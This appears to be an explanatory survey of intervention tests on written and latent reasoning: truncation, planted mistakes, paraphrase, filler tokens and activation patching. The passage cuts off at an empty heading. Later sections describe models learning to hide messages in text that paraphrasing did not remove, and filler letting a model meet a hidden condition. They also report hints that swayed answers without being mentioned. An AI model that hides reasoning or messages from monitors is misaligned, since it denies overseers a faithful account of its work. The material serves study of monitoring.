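# Testing whether reasoning steps cause the answer, in written and latent form

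## What an intervention test is, and the three forms of reasoning it is applied to

Language models often answer hard questions better when they work through intermediate steps first. An intervention test checks whether the answer depends on those steps. An experimenter changes one part of the reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares the new answer with the old one. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes. A high flip rate suggests that the model was using whatever the experimenter changed. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or may have had another way to reach the same answer.

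The reasoning comes in three forms. In a chain of thought (CoT), the model writes its steps out as text. A continuous thought is a hidden-state vector, a list of numbers from inside the network, that the model feeds back into itself as its next input in place of a written token (a word or piece of a word). A recurrent-depth model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. A latent state is either a continuous thought or the state that a recurrent-depth model carries from one loop to the next. The latent models tested range from GPT-2 to about 8 billion parameters, whereas some of the experiments on text used models with 175 billion.

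*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) notes that reading a model's written reasoning has become a candidate safety tool. It can only work if the text has some bearing on what the model does. Latent reasoning leaves no text to read, so overseers lose what *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) calls the primary artifact available for monitoring.

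### The three formats

One word problem can illustrate all three forms of reasoning. A team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more. Each current member then recruits 2 additional people. How many people are on the team? The solution takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

A model with a written chain of thought produces these steps token by token. Each token becomes part of its input, so when it writes 8 × 2 it can use the earlier 8. To produce each token, though, the model must reduce its internal state to a single choice from its vocabulary.

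Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that squeeze in a method they named Coconut. At each position a language model computes a last hidden state $h_t$, which it would normally convert into probabilities over tokens. Coconut skips the conversion and passes the vector on directly. In a general form that Aswal and colleagues give for models of this type, the next input is

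$$v_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $g$ is the identity in Coconut, so that the vector goes back in unchanged. One special marker opens the latent stretch and another closes it, after which the model returns to ordinary text.

Training is difficult because nobody has a dataset of correct continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and remove the steps in stages. At stage $k$ they replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is a fixed number of vectors per step, and train the model only on the remaining text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they used $c = 2$. For the team problem, the first stage would replace 3 + 5 = 8 with two vectors and still train the model to write the other two steps and the answer. By the third stage, six vectors would replace all three steps. The training objective rewards vectors that help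 predict the remaining text, whether or not they encode the steps they replaced.

With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut reached 34.1% accuracy on GSM8K, against 16.5% for a model trained to answer at once and 42.9% for one trained on written steps. Hao and colleagues also trained a variant that went through the same stages without continuous thoughts. It scored 21.6%, so the vectors cannot be credited with Coconut's whole gain over the direct-answer model. On ProsQA, a logic task about finding a path through linked statements, the variant scored 95.5%, against 97.0% for Coconut and 76.7% for the direct-answer model, so most of the improvement on that task came with the training schedule. Comparing the accuracy of separately trained models therefore cannot show what any one of them does with its vectors, which is what interventions are meant to test.

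CODI, the method of Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, drops the stages. A single model learns two tasks side by side. As teacher it learns to write out the steps and then the answer; as student it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The training loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = w_1 L_T + w_2 L_S + w_3 L_D$$

in which $L_T$ and $L_S$ are ordinary prediction losses for the teacher's and the student's task. The distillation term $L_D$ compares the two tasks at one token only, the colon in "The answer is:". It takes the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden activations at that token, averages it over all layers, and adjusts only the student's side. The fed-back vector also goes through a small two-layer network first, so $g$ is learned here. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training data, because the teacher could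 otherwise copy the result from that step and its activations would carry little of the reasoning. In the team problem the teacher would see the 8 and the 16 but never the line that ends in 24. CODI on GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, level with 44.1% for written reasoning. On a Llama model of 1 billion parameters the figures were 55.6% and 61.6%.

Neither method specifies what an individual vector should hold. Coconut supervises the text after the vectors and CODI supervises one state just before the answer, so an experimenter has to test whether the first vector stands for the first step. Aswal and colleagues recount that earlier researchers used patching, among other methods, to argue that CODI's vectors store intermediate values like the 8 and the 16.

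Recurrent depth puts the extra computation somewhere else. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn, from three groups of layers. The input layers $P$ turn the text $x$ into an internal representation $e$. The looped block $R$ then updates a state $s$ again and again, and after $r$ loops the output layers $C$ turn the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

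$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state starts as random noise, and every loop receives $e$ as input again. With two input layers, four looped layers and two output layers, 32 loops give the depth of a 132-layer network. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each training step, so the trained model can run with different numbers of loops at test time.

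All of this looping happens within the prediction of a single token, so a loop, unlike a written step or a continuous thought, has no position of its own in the sequence for later tokens to attend to. One loop also need not match one step of arithmetic. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tracked small sums through Huginn's loops to see whether the intermediate result appeared before the final one, and found no clear separation between them. Huginn can also write an ordinary chain of thought while it loops, so the formats are not mutually exclusive.

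### The causal graph and its effects

The same diagram fits every format. One arrow runs from the question to the reasoning and another from the reasoning to the answer. A third arrow, the direct path, runs straight from the question to the answer. It exists because the question stays in view while the model answers. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) writes the process for a question $q$, steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and answer $a$ as

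$$P(a \mid q) \propto \int P(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_n, q) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, q)\, dS$$

The $q$ inside the first factor is the direct path. Without it, the model could reach the answer only through the steps.

Some researchers add more variables to the graph. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth for the long exploratory "thinking" stage that reasoning models go through before they write a chain of thought and an answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each continuous thought as a separate variable, so that an experimenter can intervene at step $t$ and measure the effect at a later step $s$.

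Judea Pearl formalised the effects along such arrows in 2001, in a paper now online as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applies his definitions to chains of thought. These definitions require two versions of a question. In the original team problem, $x_0$, the team recruits 5 people and the reasoning, $r_0$, is 8, 16, 24. In the altered version, $x_1$, it recruits 6 and the reasoning, $r_1$, is 9, 18, 27. $Y(x, r)$ is the model's answer given question $x$ and reasoning $r$.

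The total effect compares $Y(x_1, r_1)$ with $Y(x_0, r_0)$ to measure how far the answer moves when the question changes and the reasoning changes with it. For the direct effect, the experimenter changes the question but keeps the old reasoning, which gives $Y(x_1, r_0)$. For the indirect effect, only the reasoning changes, which gives $Y(x_0, r_1)$. A model that relied only on its reasoning would answer 24 in the direct-effect case and 27 in the indirect-effect case, while a model that ignored its reasoning would answer 27 and 24. Paul and colleagues' example asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and then replaces Vulcan with Neptune. They score the effects as differences in accuracy, which is a little coarser than a flip rate because a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count.

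Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, a model might answer 27 only when both the question and the reasoning support it, and 24 otherwise. Changing only the question or only the reasoning then leaves the answer at 24, so both effects are zero, but changing both raises the answer by 3. This is consistent with Pearl's theorem, in which the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from $x_1$ to $x_0$. A zero indirect effect is therefore weak evidence that a model never uses its reasoning.

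The same problem arises in testing for necessity and sufficiency. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses both tests for activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state recorded in another. To test necessity, one spoils a component in a normal run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. To test sufficiency, one restores the component in a spoiled run and checks whether the behaviour returns. The paper compares the possible results to logic gates. If the model can get 24 either from its steps or straight from the question, the two routes form an OR gate, so spoiling the steps changes nothing, even though the steps would be enough if the question's numbers were hidden. If the model needs both the steps and the question, as when it takes the 8 from its steps and the 2 from the question, they form an AND gate, and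 restoring the 8 alone does not restore the answer.

OR gates are common enough in language models to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, which researchers call redundancy. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Aswal and colleagues likewise note that a model that keeps its accuracy after they remove its continuous thoughts may still have used those thoughts when they were present.

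### Recomputing the later steps or holding them fixed

Suppose an experimenter changes the first written step to 3 + 5 = 9. If the model continues from the error, it will probably write 9 × 2 = 18 and 9 + 18 = 27, changing the answer from 24 to 27. If the experimenter instead keeps the original second and third steps, the text still ends with 8 + 16 = 24, and the model will probably answer 24. Recomputing the later steps measures the first step's total effect on the answer, including its effect through those steps, while holding them fixed measures only its direct effect.

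Studies differ in whether the model regenerates the remaining steps after an edit or answers at once, and some use both designs. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) let the model regenerate the remaining steps after they insert a mistake or paraphrase, but ask for the answer at once after they cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* describes edits after which the model continues reasoning from a wrong but valid step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes the questions behind the two designs. Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, and planting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next.

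Latent models recompute later steps by default. If an experimenter replaces the second of six continuous thoughts, the model computes the last four from the altered sequence. To hold those four fixed, the experimenter has to record them in the original run and write them back in. A related technique, path patching, sends a change to only one chosen component, whereas ordinary patching usually affects everything downstream, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. In their recurrent-depth model, Geiping and colleagues chose the random start and the repeated input because earlier work had linked them to convergence on the same final state from any starting point. Later loops may therefore correct an early change, leaving the answer the same even if the model depends heavily on looping.

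### Four edits and their latent counterparts

Lanham and colleagues designed four edits to test written reasoning. Truncation and corruption (adding a mistake) test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled. Filler tests whether reasoning helps only because extra tokens allow more computation. Paraphrase tests for information hidden in the wording that a human reader would miss. The table shows all four edits applied to the team problem, with the nearest latent operation beside each.

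| Edit | Written steps | Continuous thoughts | Recurrent depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keep 3 + 5 = 8, delete the rest, ask for the answer | Close the latent stretch after two vectors instead of six | Go to the output layers after 8 loops instead of 32 |
| Corruption | Change the first step to 3 + 5 = 9 and let the model continue | Insert a vector from a question whose first sum is 9, or add noise | Replace or disturb the state between two loops |
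| Paraphrase | Write "the team now has eight people" and let the model continue | No obvious counterpart | No obvious counterpart |
| Filler | Put a row of dots in place of the steps | Put zeros, an average vector or learned pause tokens in place of the thoughts | Reset the state to fresh noise and loop on |

The pairs in the table match only loosely. Truncating Coconut's latent reasoning can move the remaining steps into words instead of removing them. Hao and colleagues expected this when they ended the latent stretch early on ProsQA, because the training stages had taught the model to write out the remaining steps. Corruption also differs between the two forms, because a written step with a mistake in it is still a sentence, while a vector with noise added may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model met in training. A changed answer may then show only that the experimenter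 disrupted the network. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching with states from a real run, and they point out that zero has no special meaning as an activation.

A closer match to filler is a variant of Coconut that Hao and colleagues call "pause as thought". It keeps the staged training but replaces the continuous thoughts with learned pause tokens, so the model gets extra positions to compute in but passes no vector from one to the next. It scored 24.1% on GSM8K. The match is inexact because Hao and colleagues trained their model to work with pauses, while Lanham and colleagues gave dots to a model that normally reasoned in sentences.

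Paraphrase is the hardest intervention to carry over from written steps to vectors. A reader can check that "the team now has eight people" means the same as 3 + 5 = 8 without using the model, but there is no such independent way to read a vector. An experimenter could substitute a vector from another problem whose first sum is also 8, but whether the two vectors are equivalent in the model is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

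### Reliance and faithfulness

All these tests measure causal reliance, which is how much the answer depends on the content of the reasoning steps. This differs from faithfulness, which means that the stated reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Many papers call reliance "faithfulness", partly because reliance is much easier to measure. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the text against the model's real reasoning because they had no separate access to it.

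Reliance without faithfulness can occur when a prompt contains a hint at the answer. The model writes an argument that never mentions the hint, and the argument then leads it to the hinted option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning and how much reaches the answer directly. With one hint, a significant part of the influence on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed through the written reasoning on both datasets tested. With another, the Metadata hint, the direct path typically dominated. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledge using a hint less than 20% of the time. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that evidence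 that a model uses its written steps does not guarantee that those steps include all the computation that mattered.

Whether reasoning can be faithful without reliance depends on how strictly faithfulness is defined. Suppose a model silently computes 8, 16 and 24 while it reads the team problem, and then writes out exactly those steps. Deleting the text doesn't change the answer, yet the text correctly describes the calculation. Lanham and colleagues allow for this case, writing that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful. On a stricter reading, the written steps must themselves help produce the answer, which makes reliance necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. Intervention studies mostly use the stricter reading. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that the test then counts a model as unfaithful when it gives the correct answer despite a planted mistake,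 even though this is perhaps what its users would want.

There is some evidence that the two properties vary separately in practice. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning mainly on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. It found low reliance, where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, mostly on questions where that belief was strong.

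For a latent state, researchers can directly test only whether the answer relies on it. A vector is not a statement, so it cannot be true or false until someone translates it into words, and the translation also needs checking.

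## Four edits to written reasoning: truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham and colleagues applied their four edits, now the standard tests of written reasoning, to a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human feedback to act as an assistant. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 reasoning chains for each question. They treated each sentence in a chain as one step. The chains averaged four steps, and 89% had between three and six.

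The prompt separates the reasoning from the answer. The model reasons after the words "Let's think step by step", and a new message then asks for the single most likely answer. This lets an experimenter put any text between the question and the final request. In all four tests, the model can still answer directly from the question, without using that text.

### Truncation and the area over the curve

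In one problem from AQuA, a set of algebra problems, 30% of an imaginary people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its chain of thought, the model restated the 30%, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and named option D.

Lanham and colleagues truncated each chain after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, and asked the model to answer immediately each time. They counted how often its answer matched the one it gave after the complete chain. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence or none, the rest of the chain was probably post-hoc.

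The share of matching answers, plotted against the share of the chain kept, usually rises towards 100%. The area over the curve (AOC) is the space between that curve and the 100% line. It is close to 0 when the model's answer is settled from the start, and larger when later steps keep changing it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, approximate the area with trapezoids. If $m_n(k)$ is the share of matching answers when an $n$-step chain keeps $k$ steps, that rule gives

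$$A_n = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_n(k-1)+m_n(k)}{2}, \qquad \text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n A_n$$

where $w_n$ is the share of chains that have $n$ steps. Lanham and colleagues use this weighting to combine chains of different lengths.

Suppose that for three-step chains the answers match 40% of the time with no steps, 55% with one, 85% with two and 100% with all three. The three trapezoids have average heights of 0.475, 0.70 and 0.925, so $A_3 = 1 - 2.1/3 = 0.30$. If half the task's chains have three steps and the other half have four, and the score for four-step chains is 0.20, the task's score is the average of the two, 0.25.

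In practice the score cannot get close to 1. A model that guessed at random among five options until it saw the last step would still match its final answer 20% of the time, and its score on three-step chains would be 0.67. The maximum score is lower for questions with fewer options, so comparisons between tasks are only approximate.

| Task | Content | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Change in points |
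|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
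| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

On AQuA the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks. Most of the change on AQuA came in the last two steps. The model almost always states its conclusion there, so some of the effect may come from copying the option letter rather than using the calculation.

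A task can have a high truncation score even when reasoning does not improve accuracy, because reasoning can change many answers without making them better on balance. LogiQA has the second-highest truncation score, but reasoning raises its accuracy by only one point. HellaSwag has a higher truncation score than four other tasks, but reasoning lowers its accuracy. Across the seven tasks other than AQuA, the rank correlation between truncation score and accuracy gain is close to zero.

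The scores track the model's accuracy without reasoning much more closely. They are highest on tasks where that accuracy is low and lowest where it is high, with TruthfulQA the only clear exception. On ARC Easy, the model answers 96% of questions correctly without reasoning, which leaves few answers for a chain to change. Redundant reasoning would produce the task's score of 0.02, so the score does not show that the model makes no use of what it writes.

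### Planted mistakes

To plant a mistake, Lanham and colleagues gave a language model the question and one sentence from the chain, and asked it to rewrite the sentence with at least one error. They replaced the original sentence with this version, deleted everything after it, and let the original model write the rest of the chain before it answered. In the Huhulian question, the edit changed 24% to 20%. The model then correctly calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%. None of the options was 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

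The nearest option was actually 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had chosen it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the error to 6%. A list of options can therefore hide a model's reliance on its written reasoning. Weak edits can hide it too. Lanham and colleagues judged the planted mistakes plausible at least 80% of the time, so some edits may not have introduced a real error.

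Resampling pushes the score in the other direction, because the model samples its continuation at random and may reach a different answer on a second attempt even without an error. For the paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often two independent chains agree by chance. The same variation affects the mistakes test and may partly explain why all eight tasks score higher on it than on the truncation test. Still, the two tests rank the tasks in almost the same order, so the differences between tasks do not depend on one kind of edit.

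### Model size and difficulty

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using a simpler measure, how often the answer with a full chain differs from the answer with no chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On the six tasks other than AQuA and LogiQA, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model, so reliance on reasoning was greatest at a middle size on those tasks. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models could not yet use it.

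Experiments with addition support the idea that a model relies less on its written reasoning when a question is easy for it. Lanham and colleagues asked models for sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and let them answer freely. On each kind of sum, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Models of a given size also did this more often on easier sums. A developer who wants a model to depend on its written steps may therefore have to choose a less capable one.

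All of these models were fine-tuned on human feedback. Lanham and colleagues note that a model without this fine-tuning might depend more on its own text, because its training rewards plausible continuations of the preceding text.

### The same tests on decomposed questions

If task difficulty alone determined how much a model relies on its written reasoning, changing the prompt would make little difference. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three prompts on one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 questions from four tasks. The ordinary prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question, then received the original question with all the subanswers.

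In one example, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Decomposition splits this into two subquestions, with the answers 1996 and 2004, and the model compares the dates.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score, out of 100 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
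| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Ordinary chains and single-text decompositions gave nearly the same accuracy and truncation scores, but a planted mistake changed three times as many answers in the decompositions. One likely reason is that a decomposed answer uses each subanswer directly. For example, changing the date for The Shins to 2006 reverses the comparison, whereas a mistake in an ordinary chain may be in a detail the answer doesn't depend on. Because truncation and planted mistakes can give such different results, one test cannot replace the other.

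The last row reports a different kind of test, adapted from earlier work on biased prompts, in which the user always says they believe a wrong option is correct. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention this suggestion in its reasoning. Single-text decomposition lost the most accuracy, even though the model followed its written steps more closely than in an ordinary chain. Factored decomposition lost the least, probably because the model worked out the subanswers without seeing the suggestion. Its higher reliance came with a drop of about four points in accuracy, though it still beat the 79.7% the model reached with worked examples alone.

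### Paraphrase

Lanham and colleagues suggest two ways training might encourage a model to hide information in its wording. A penalty on long answers could reward compressed messages, and a penalty on certain content could reward disguising it. To test for hidden information, they had a language model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, to avoid steering the text towards an answer. They reworded only the beginning because the end usually contains the answer. The original model then wrote the remaining steps and answered.

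On almost every task, accuracy hardly changed, however much of the chain was reworded. If the wording had carried a hidden message, rewording half the chain should have spoiled the message and left the model to start again. On most tasks, the share of answers that stayed the same rose steadily as the reworded part grew, which fits a model that reads the ordinary meaning. Six-step chains on AQuA and LogiQA showed a flatter pattern in the early steps, but no loss of accuracy.

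This result applies only to information carried by the phrasing. A paraphrase keeps the facts and usually their order, so it would keep a message the model had encoded in its choice of facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites later experiments in which models trained under badly chosen rewards learned to hide messages in text, and paraphrasing was not enough to prevent this.

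### Filler in models without special training

For the filler test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with repeated ellipses and asked for the answer immediately. They tried filler lengths from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for that question, in steps of five tokens. If ellipses raised accuracy as much as sentences did, the content of the sentences could be irrelevant.

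Adding dots did not improve accuracy on any of the eight tasks, and long rows of them slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that such sequences may have been unlike the model's training data. The result is evidence that the model's gains from reasoning came from what it wrote. It is weaker evidence about other models, because a model may need training before it can use filler tokens.

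### Training a model to use blank tokens

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a small network can learn to use filler dots. They trained a four-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the task is to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits, and the last digit of 10 is zero.

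One way to solve the puzzle is to add every pair, then check whether any total plus a third string equals zero. The pair sums don't depend on one another, so the network can use each dot to add one pair in one layer and check for a matching third string in the next. At the answer token, it only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, the network reached 100% accuracy with dots but stayed at 66%, close to chance, without them, although Pfau and colleagues trained the version without dots for five times as many passes through the data.

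To check whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained network except for its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a version of the puzzle that the network could solve without dots. Accuracy on that version was 100% with only 2% of the dots, so the retrained layer did not by itself cause the earlier rise in accuracy with more dots.

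Learning to use the dots was hard. Half of the training examples contained written chains that listed the pair sums, and the other half contained dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as with no intermediate tokens. When later steps in the written chains depended on earlier results, the skill failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary explanations usually have that form, which gave them a reason to doubt that the language models of 2024 would benefit from filler.

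On a second puzzle, which involves matching pairs after undoing a shift in their digits, the best accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. The share of the benefit from reasoning that filler recovers is

$$\frac{\text{filler} - \text{none}}{\text{written} - \text{none}} = \frac{93.6 - 78.7}{95.1 - 78.7} \approx 0.91$$

For Lanham and colleagues' model, the same share was zero or slightly negative on the tasks where reasoning helped.

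Goyal, Ji and colleagues had already tried a version for general language tasks in *Think before you speak* (2023). They added a learned "pause" token to the vocabulary and scattered copies through the training text, but did not train the model to predict them. They then put 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. A model with 1 billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given text, but its accuracy on grade-school maths rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only at fine-tuning gave mixed results, and putting plain dots before an ordinary model's answer gave no improvement. Coconut's "pause as thought" variant uses the same kind of token.

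Unlike written reasoning, filler tokens do not let a model perform a longer sequence of dependent operations. A model with $L$ layers performs about $L$ operations in sequence at each position. When it writes a token, the result goes back in at the first layer, so a chain of $M$ tokens allows roughly $M \times L$ operations in sequence, as Goyal and colleagues explain. A filler dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it returns nothing to the first layer. Adding $M$ dots adds $M$ positions that work in parallel, but the longest sequence of dependent operations is still about $L$. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler remains in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, even if the number of dots grows as any polynomial in the input length. Written steps can take it outside that class. Filler therefore suits problems that split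 into many independent parts, like 3SUM, but not long calculations in which each step depends on the previous one.

### Filler gains in recent models

Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Ryan Greenblatt reported this in posts from 2025 and 2026 on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a result on questions that require three linked facts, where a count of 300 numbers before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

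Greenblatt also found gains from repeating the question, which fits *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025). In that paper, giving the prompt twice to models that were not using reasoning significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. Unlike dots, repetition may produce part of its gain by helping the model read the question better. In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model processes the start of a question before the end is available. With a second copy, every part of the question can draw on every other part.

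Brauer and colleagues tested two models whose internal states are open to researchers, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each prompt included five worked examples that also contained filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When the task was to recall one fact and add a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. It rose only three points when the task was to recall two facts and add them. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but filler placed before the question had no effect.

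They then tested whether the filler dots held information about the question. They used 500 pairs of questions, each pair with the same number to add but different facts. For each pair, they ran the model on both questions and used activation patching to copy the internal states at the dots from the first run into the second. If the dots carried the recalled fact, the second run should move towards the first question's answer. With 100 dots, that answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and it became the output in 13% of cases.

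On the systems of equations, the same transplant changed 34.7% of answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. Most of the changes were therefore disruption, so the flip rate alone would overstate how often the model adopted the transplanted value. The rise of one specific answer from 236th to 15th place is better evidence, because random damage would not favour it. Brauer and colleagues also located the two recalled facts at different dots. Transplanting the 12 positions that held the first fact produced 93% of the full effect on the answer's rank, while the other 41 positions contributed little.

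Baherwani and colleagues found more varied results across 13 models and three tasks, with gains of up to 13 points. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences and lists of animals. Every kind helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code, none helped it with nested arithmetic, and only some helped it multiply four-digit numbers. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered its multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples but raised it when there were ten. Lanham and colleagues used dots without worked examples, so the prompt, as well as the older model, may partly explain their null result.

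### What a filler gain shows

When filler raises accuracy, the natural explanation is that the model did useful computation that does not appear in the text. Filler is the same for every question, so a reader could not recover that computation from it. The transplants support this explanation for DeepSeek because they show that specific facts pass from the question through the dots to the answer.

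Filler can also raise accuracy without hidden computation about the question. In one experiment on multiplication without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The dots could then hold no information about the question, but the gain remained. They suggest that the extra tokens changed how the model spread its attention, or shifted the position of the answer. Filler can also change the form of the output. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, largely because the model stopped giving short answers. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't establish hidden computation about the question unless a transplant or blocking experiment confirms it.

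A confirmed gain from filler shows that a model can compute across tokens without stating what it computes. It doesn't show that the model does so while writing an ordinary chain of thought, because the model had no sentences to work with in the filler condition. Brauer and colleagues leave open what models trained to reason do internally when they can reason in words, but they did compare internal states under dots and under written steps on the systems of equations. With written steps, each intermediate value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in order of network depth, as they do when the model answers immediately, but were spread over more positions.

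A model could use unstated computation for a purpose that does not appear in its text, which is a concern for oversight. In a synthetic test by Baherwani and colleagues, filler allowed Claude Opus 4.5 to meet a hidden arithmetic condition on its answers without losing accuracy on the visible task. They do not claim that this would defeat a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour. An overseer may also be able to get evidence from a model's internal states. Brauer and colleagues examined only the states at the filler positions, without being told the correct values, and found the key intermediate value among the two highest-ranked numbers in 82% of the equations that DeepSeek solved. Their tasks all had intermediate results that fit in a word or a number, and none of the models was trying to conceal them.

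## Corrupting and resampling steps in long reasoning traces

The chains that Lanham and colleagues edited in 2023 averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write much longer ones, usually called traces, because their developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

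One of these problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. At sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, which takes 19 bits. It then identifies the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, rechecks its calculations and works out why 20 was wrong.

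Traces like this are hard to test with a single edit. If an experimenter plants an error, the model may find and repair it, as it did with its own 20. The final answer then stays the same, even though the error changed much of what the model wrote. If the experimenter deletes the line with 419,430, the model can calculate the number again. Bogdan and colleagues found that truncating the trace and forcing an immediate answer missed the importance of sentence 13 entirely. That sentence puts the model on the path to the right answer, but the model doesn't reach 19 until more than 20 sentences later.

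### Likelihood scores

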